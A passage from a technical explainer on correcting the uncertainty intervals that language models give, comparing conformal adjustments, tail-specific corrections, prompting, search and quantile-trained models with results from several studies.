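The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of nine projects the officer might have had. For one set in ten, the corrected intervals will cover less than 77% of new costs. With 500 past projects, coverage will nearly always be within three percentage points of the target.

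### Two versions tested on language models

Epstein and colleagues applied this method to their Fermi questions, learning the correction from 500 questions and testing it on another 500. Their bounds are powers of ten and the correction applies to the exponents, so a correction of 2 turns an interval from 10³ to 10⁵ into one from 10¹ to 10⁷. Coverage came close to the target at every level. Averaged over three models, the interval score improved by 25% at the 90% target, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

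The corrected 99% intervals may still be too wide to be useful. GPT-4o-mini's average score for them was 109. The score is the interval's width in powers of ten, plus 200 for each power of ten by which the answer falls outside it. If 1% of the answers still missed, the average width plus twice the average size of a miss would equal 109, so either the intervals or the remaining misses would average well over ten powers of ten. The 99% correction is the fifth-largest of 500 errors, and it applies equally to questions the model knows well.

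Hobor and colleagues scaled the correction to each interval instead. They divided the error of each past estimate by the width of its interval and took a high quantile q of these ratios. The new interval is the estimate plus or minus q times the old width. Wider intervals therefore get larger corrections. Coverage approached 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset.

The paper describes the typical q of 2 to 5 as widening the intervals two to five times. But its formula makes the new width 2q times the old one, so the intervals became 4 to 10 times as wide.

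The calibration samples were also small. Each group had at most 100 answers, and 30% of them went into learning the correction. With 30 cases and a 95% target, the largest error sets the correction. Hobor and colleagues advise using at least 15 cases, but guaranteeing 95% coverage takes at least 19. With 15, a new error has only a 15/16 (about 94%) chance of not exceeding the largest of them.

### Correct coverage with unbalanced tails

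Both versions treat misses above and below the interval as the same kind of error. The table shows the effect on the mirrored forecast for the payroll project, which had a correct p5 of 19 but a p95 of only 181. The percentages assume the officer has enough past data to learn each correction exactly.

| Correction | 90% interval | Costs below | Costs above | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 to 181 | 5% | 28% | 67% |
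| Same amount on both sides | −160 to 360 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Same ratio on both sides | 9 to 379 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Separate ratio for each side | 19 to 518 | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Widening both sides by the same amount restores 90% coverage but leaves every miss above the interval, so the reserve would still run out twice as often as the officer planned. Widening both sides by the same ratio keeps the lower bound positive, but the misses are nearly as lopsided because this also widens the lower side, which was already correct.

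Hobor and colleagues' method also gives −160 to 360 here, because the forecast is already symmetric around its median. With a q of 2, their lower bound is negative whenever the original interval is wider than half the estimate. Replacing a negative bound with zero makes the interval look more sensible but doesn't change the imbalance, because no cost would have fallen below zero anyway.

A single correction also can't account for differences in risk between cases. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, tested this on a year of hourly British prices, using statistical models and a neural network instead of a language model. The network's 90% intervals contained 12% of the prices above £200 per megawatt-hour. Conformal adjustment brought overall coverage to its target but raised coverage of these high prices only to 19%, because it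 shifted the bounds by the same amount in every hour. Combining the network with two other models raised coverage of the high prices to 65% without widening the intervals.

These hours were picked by their outcomes, so even a perfect forecaster's intervals would probably cover fewer than 90% of them. But this selection doesn't explain the gain from combining models, because the overall CRPS improved as well. The other models added information about when spikes were likely, which no correction to the network's intervals could supply.

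### Separate corrections on the log scale

The officer can avoid the imbalance by learning a separate correction for each bound. For the upper bound, they divide each of the n past costs by its stated p95, sort the ratios from smallest to largest, and take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. For the lower bound, they do the same with the stated p5 divided by the cost. If the resulting ratios are 2.4 and 1.3, they multiply the upper bound by 2.4 and divide the lower bound by 1.3, so an interval of 60 to 250 becomes 46 to 600. Using ratios is the same as adding a correction on the log scale, so the lower bound stays positive.

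Correcting each end of an interval separately takes more data than correcting both together, because each end may miss only half of the allowed share of outcomes. A 90% interval then needs at least 19 past cases instead of 9, and a 99% interval needs 199 instead of 99. In general, an interval that should miss a share α of outcomes needs at least 2/α − 1 cases.

A reliable correction needs more than the minimum of 19 cases. With 19, the correction to the p95 is the largest ratio, and there is a one-in-ten chance that more than 11% of new costs will exceed the corrected p95. With 199, the correction is the tenth-largest ratio, and the exceedance rate will typically be between 3.5% and 6.5%. Heavy tails make small samples even less reliable. If one of the 19 projects were like the workflow job that cost 280 times its budget, every later p95 could be hundreds of times too high.

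Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, prove that correcting each end of the interval separately keeps the misses on each side within their own limit. In their simulations with a long lower tail, the usual correction reached roughly the right overall coverage but missed too often in the long tail and too rarely in the short one. Separate corrections balanced the misses but made the intervals slightly wider.

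A correction should be able to move a bound in either direction. In the earlier example of 10 to 259, the forecast is centered too low and both bounds should double, which moves the lower one inwards. One version that Cuonzo and Deliu tried can only move bounds outwards, and it left far too few misses in the short tail.

Researchers already correct the lower and upper bounds separately in other work. Katona, de Jong and Gunawardena (2025) did so in *Uncertainty Quantification for Reduced-Order Surrogate Models Applied to Cloud Microphysics* because the quantities they predict, the amounts of water in droplets of different sizes, can't be negative and are often near zero. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which predicts how well AI models perform from the computing power used to train them, allots half of the permitted misses to each tail of the log errors. If the errors are symmetric, however,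 separate bounds may be wider than necessary because each uses only part of the data, according to *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (2026).

None of these tests used quantiles stated by a language model. But the method needs only the bounds and the true values, so Hobor and colleagues could apply it to the answers they already have.

### When new questions differ from old ones

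The argument about ranks fails if new questions are harder than the old ones or hard in a different way. In the FreeCiv forecasts described earlier, for example, the models' p75s were too low in eight of nine families of questions and too high in the ninth, world wonders. A correction learned from all nine together would raise the p75s for wonders, which were already too high. The overall exceedance rate could then be exactly 25% even though the rates for most families were wrong.

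*Practical Scaling Laws* makes the related point that if the new cases lie beyond the old ones in some direction, such as size, the calibration cases should be predictions that also extrapolated in that direction. An officer who learns a correction from small office projects shouldn't expect it to hold for a payroll system.

Even finished projects of the right kind can be a misleading sample, because some of the projects with the worst overruns may still be under way. A correction can also become outdated when the developer updates the model or the officer changes the prompt.

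Wu and Griffin point out that a correction fitted once fixes only the average error over the sample, so it is wrong in any period when the error differs from that average. They instead fit a curve that relabels a forecast's percentiles, and they update it after each outcome. For instance, if 95% of recent outcomes fell below the stated p99, the stated p99 becomes the new p95. For forecasts of exchange rates and US inflation, this generally made the PIT values more uniform, and it improved accuracy mainly where the original forecasts were miscalibrated.

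Relabeling a stated percentile as the p90 works only if that percentile is high enough to cover about 90% of outcomes. In the measles forecasts, only 21% of outcomes fell below the p90, the highest percentile the models gave, so none of their stated percentiles could be relabeled. A conformal correction would still work, because it can move the bound as far as needed, based on past errors.

Another approach changes the requested level after every outcome. Cuonzo and Deliu do this separately for each bound:

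new level = old level + γ × (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell beyond the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the level adjusts. With a target of 5% and a γ of 0.02, one cost above the p95 lowers the level from 5% to 3.1%, which raises the next upper bound. A cost below the p95 raises the level from 5% to 5.1%.

In the long run the exceedance rate approaches 5% even if the projects keep changing, but the proof guarantees a rate within one percentage point of that only after about 4,850 outcomes. Hourly electricity prices provide that many in seven months, but a council will never have that many projects.

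### Corrections without past answers

Epstein and colleagues also tried to get wider intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. They asked for the exponent alone and took the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. Starting with the most probable integer, they added more integers until the total probability passed the target. The interval runs from the smallest of these integers to the largest.

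Coverage rose from around 60% to between 85% and 90%, as described earlier, but the interval scores were less impressive. Lower scores are better.

| Target | Stated intervals | Token probabilities | Conformal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

At the 90% target, the score got worse even though coverage rose. Epstein and colleagues also describe rescaling the probabilities with a temperature tuned on training questions, which again requires known answers. They tested the method on only one model because the other providers didn't reveal enough token probabilities.

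An interval made up of the most probable values can also leave out more of the long tail than of the short one, as Ben's did. Skew probably matters less here, though, because the values are exponents. The study doesn't report how many misses fell above the intervals and how many fell below.

The paper also proposes asking for the same 90% interval many times, then taking the p5 of the lower bounds and the p95 of the upper bounds. This relies on the perception-tunnel theory. With the earlier example's 65% slices, the lower bounds are spread evenly between percentiles 3.25 and 38.25, so their p5 is at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, the correct percentile. The same calculation puts the p95 of the upper bounds at the 95th percentile, and both results hold for any slice size.

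If the theory is right, 100 repetitions are usually enough to place the lower bound within about 1.5 percentile points of the true p5. But Epstein and colleagues report no test of the method, and the theory fits the available coverage data poorly. If a model gives the same interval every time, the method returns that interval unchanged. Like the probes on activations, the method recovers only the model's own uncertainty, so if the full distribution is centered too low, as the measles forecasts seem to be, the recovered p95 will also be too low.

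### Prompting and search

The easiest improvement is to state the confidence level. This raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68% to 75% in Qin and Andriushchenko's benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained about as much. The log interval score improved from 11.4 to 7.3 for GPT-5.4 and from 10.7 to 7.0 for Opus, so the extra coverage more than made up for the extra width.

An officer who needs 90% coverage could also ask for a 95% or 99% interval, since recent models widen their intervals somewhat when the target rises. But the only way to learn which request gives 90% coverage is to check past answers against the true values, and the upper bound of a wider interval may still be too low. Naming the subject and asking for more reasoning had mixed effects, as described in the previous section.

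Qin and Andriushchenko found that background text generally improved both coverage and scores, and that a search tool helped open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 the most. They suggest that the weaker models mainly lacked information. Search didn't appear to make stronger models' intervals more reliable, though the differences were small. GPT-5.1's intervals contained 76 to 78% of the true values with background text alone, depending on reasoning effort, and 74.6% with the search tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5's contained 70 to 73% with background text and 68.0% with search.

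In a small test by Hobor and colleagues, web search made estimates of population statistics worse overall. The models could run up to five searches per question, on 25 questions from each of the four datasets. Search brought their estimates closer to the truth only 39.8% of the time. The median error rose by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but that comparison covers only 32 questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

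The exact answers were probably unpublished, so a search may have turned up a figure for a slightly different group or year, and the model may have relied on it too heavily. The test measured the accuracy of the estimates and doesn't report how search affected the intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko measured coverage, but didn't count misses above and below the intervals separately.

### Models trained to output quantiles

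A developer with many thousands of past cases can train a model to give quantiles directly. Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs 200 quantiles of the log price, and trained the model on product descriptions using pinball loss.

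| Data | Training listings | Average error of the p50 | CRPS improvement | Average calibration gap | 95% interval width, relative to price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 500,000 | 17% | 75% | 4.2 points | 0.92 |
| Used cars | 350,000 | 6% | 92% | 5.4 points | 0.20 |
| Boats | 8,000 | 21% | 73% | 7.6 points | 1.28 |

The CRPS improvement is measured against a forecaster who predicts the overall price distribution for every item. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with hundreds or thousands of example prices, had average errors of 39% on Amazon products, 275% on used cars and 30% on boats.

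The calibration gap compares each quantile's level with the share of prices below it and averages the differences over all 200 quantiles. This average hides errors in the upper tail. If prices exceeded every quantile above the p90 twice as often as they should, the average gap would grow by only 0.5 points. Vedula and colleagues don't report coverage for the p95 or for any interval.

They also removed listings with implausible prices, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify them. Many were clearly mistakes, such as a Mercedes listed at one dollar, and human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the decisions they checked. But this removed about a sixth of the Amazon listings, and the researchers filtered the test data too, which made the upper tail easier to predict by removing surprising prices.

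Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, give each quantile its own special token at the end of the input, so that the model can use different parts of the text for the p10 and the p90. They also add eight similar past cases with their outcome distributions. They trained Qwen3, another open model family, to predict Airbnb listing prices and how long it takes for Stack Overflow questions to be answered.

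The waiting times are closer to the officer's problem. For the 4-billion-parameter model, adding similar cases reduced the average error across nine percentiles from 267% to 99%, and the special tokens reduced it to 84%. The same two steps raised the CRPS improvement over a simple reference forecast from 7% to 30%, and then to 34%.

The tokens also halved the width of the 90% intervals, which Zhu and colleagues count as a success. Without coverage figures, we can't tell whether the new intervals are too narrow. In a comparison of training methods on Airbnb prices, models trained with pinball loss gave 95% intervals about 40 times as wide as those from the method the researchers preferred, but had better CRPS.

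Their data also make the upper tail look thinner than it is. They dropped all answers that took more than 12 hours. They kept questions and listings with as few as four observed outcomes and calculated target percentiles from p1 to p99 by interpolating between those outcomes. With four outcomes, the target p99 is almost equal to the largest. A new outcome exceeds the largest of four earlier independent ones 20% of the time, so a model that matched these targets would set its p99s far too low.

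Zhu and colleagues also prompted Claude Sonnet 4 for nine percentiles of the waiting times, giving it the same eight similar cases. They report that it tended to set the high percentiles too low, but they don't say how often. Its average error was 145%, which they attribute mainly to the upper percentiles. An estimate that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, so some percentiles must have been far too high. Mostly low forecasts with a few very large overestimates would fit both findings, and the measles forecasts had the same pattern.

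### Training on a proper score

A developer could also keep the ordinary chatbot format and train the model to give better intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko propose using the log interval score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries answers and training favors those that score well, but they haven't tested this. The score is proper, which means a model gets its best expected score by giving bounds that match its actual uncertainty.

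Training would need many questions, because a single outcome is noisy evidence about a tail. As with the raw pinball loss, a p95 of 181 for the payroll project would score better than the correct 518 about three times in four. Answers in the wrong units would add more noise.

Simulated worlds could reduce the noise in scoring. With 1,000 continuations of each game, as in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a developer could score a p95 against the whole distribution of outcomes, and the correct value would nearly always score best. But a model might learn how quickly FreeCiv civilizations grow instead of how to judge uncertainty. A developer could check for this by training on one simulation, then testing the model on questions about measles or finished projects and counting separately how often the outcomes exceed the p5 and the p95.
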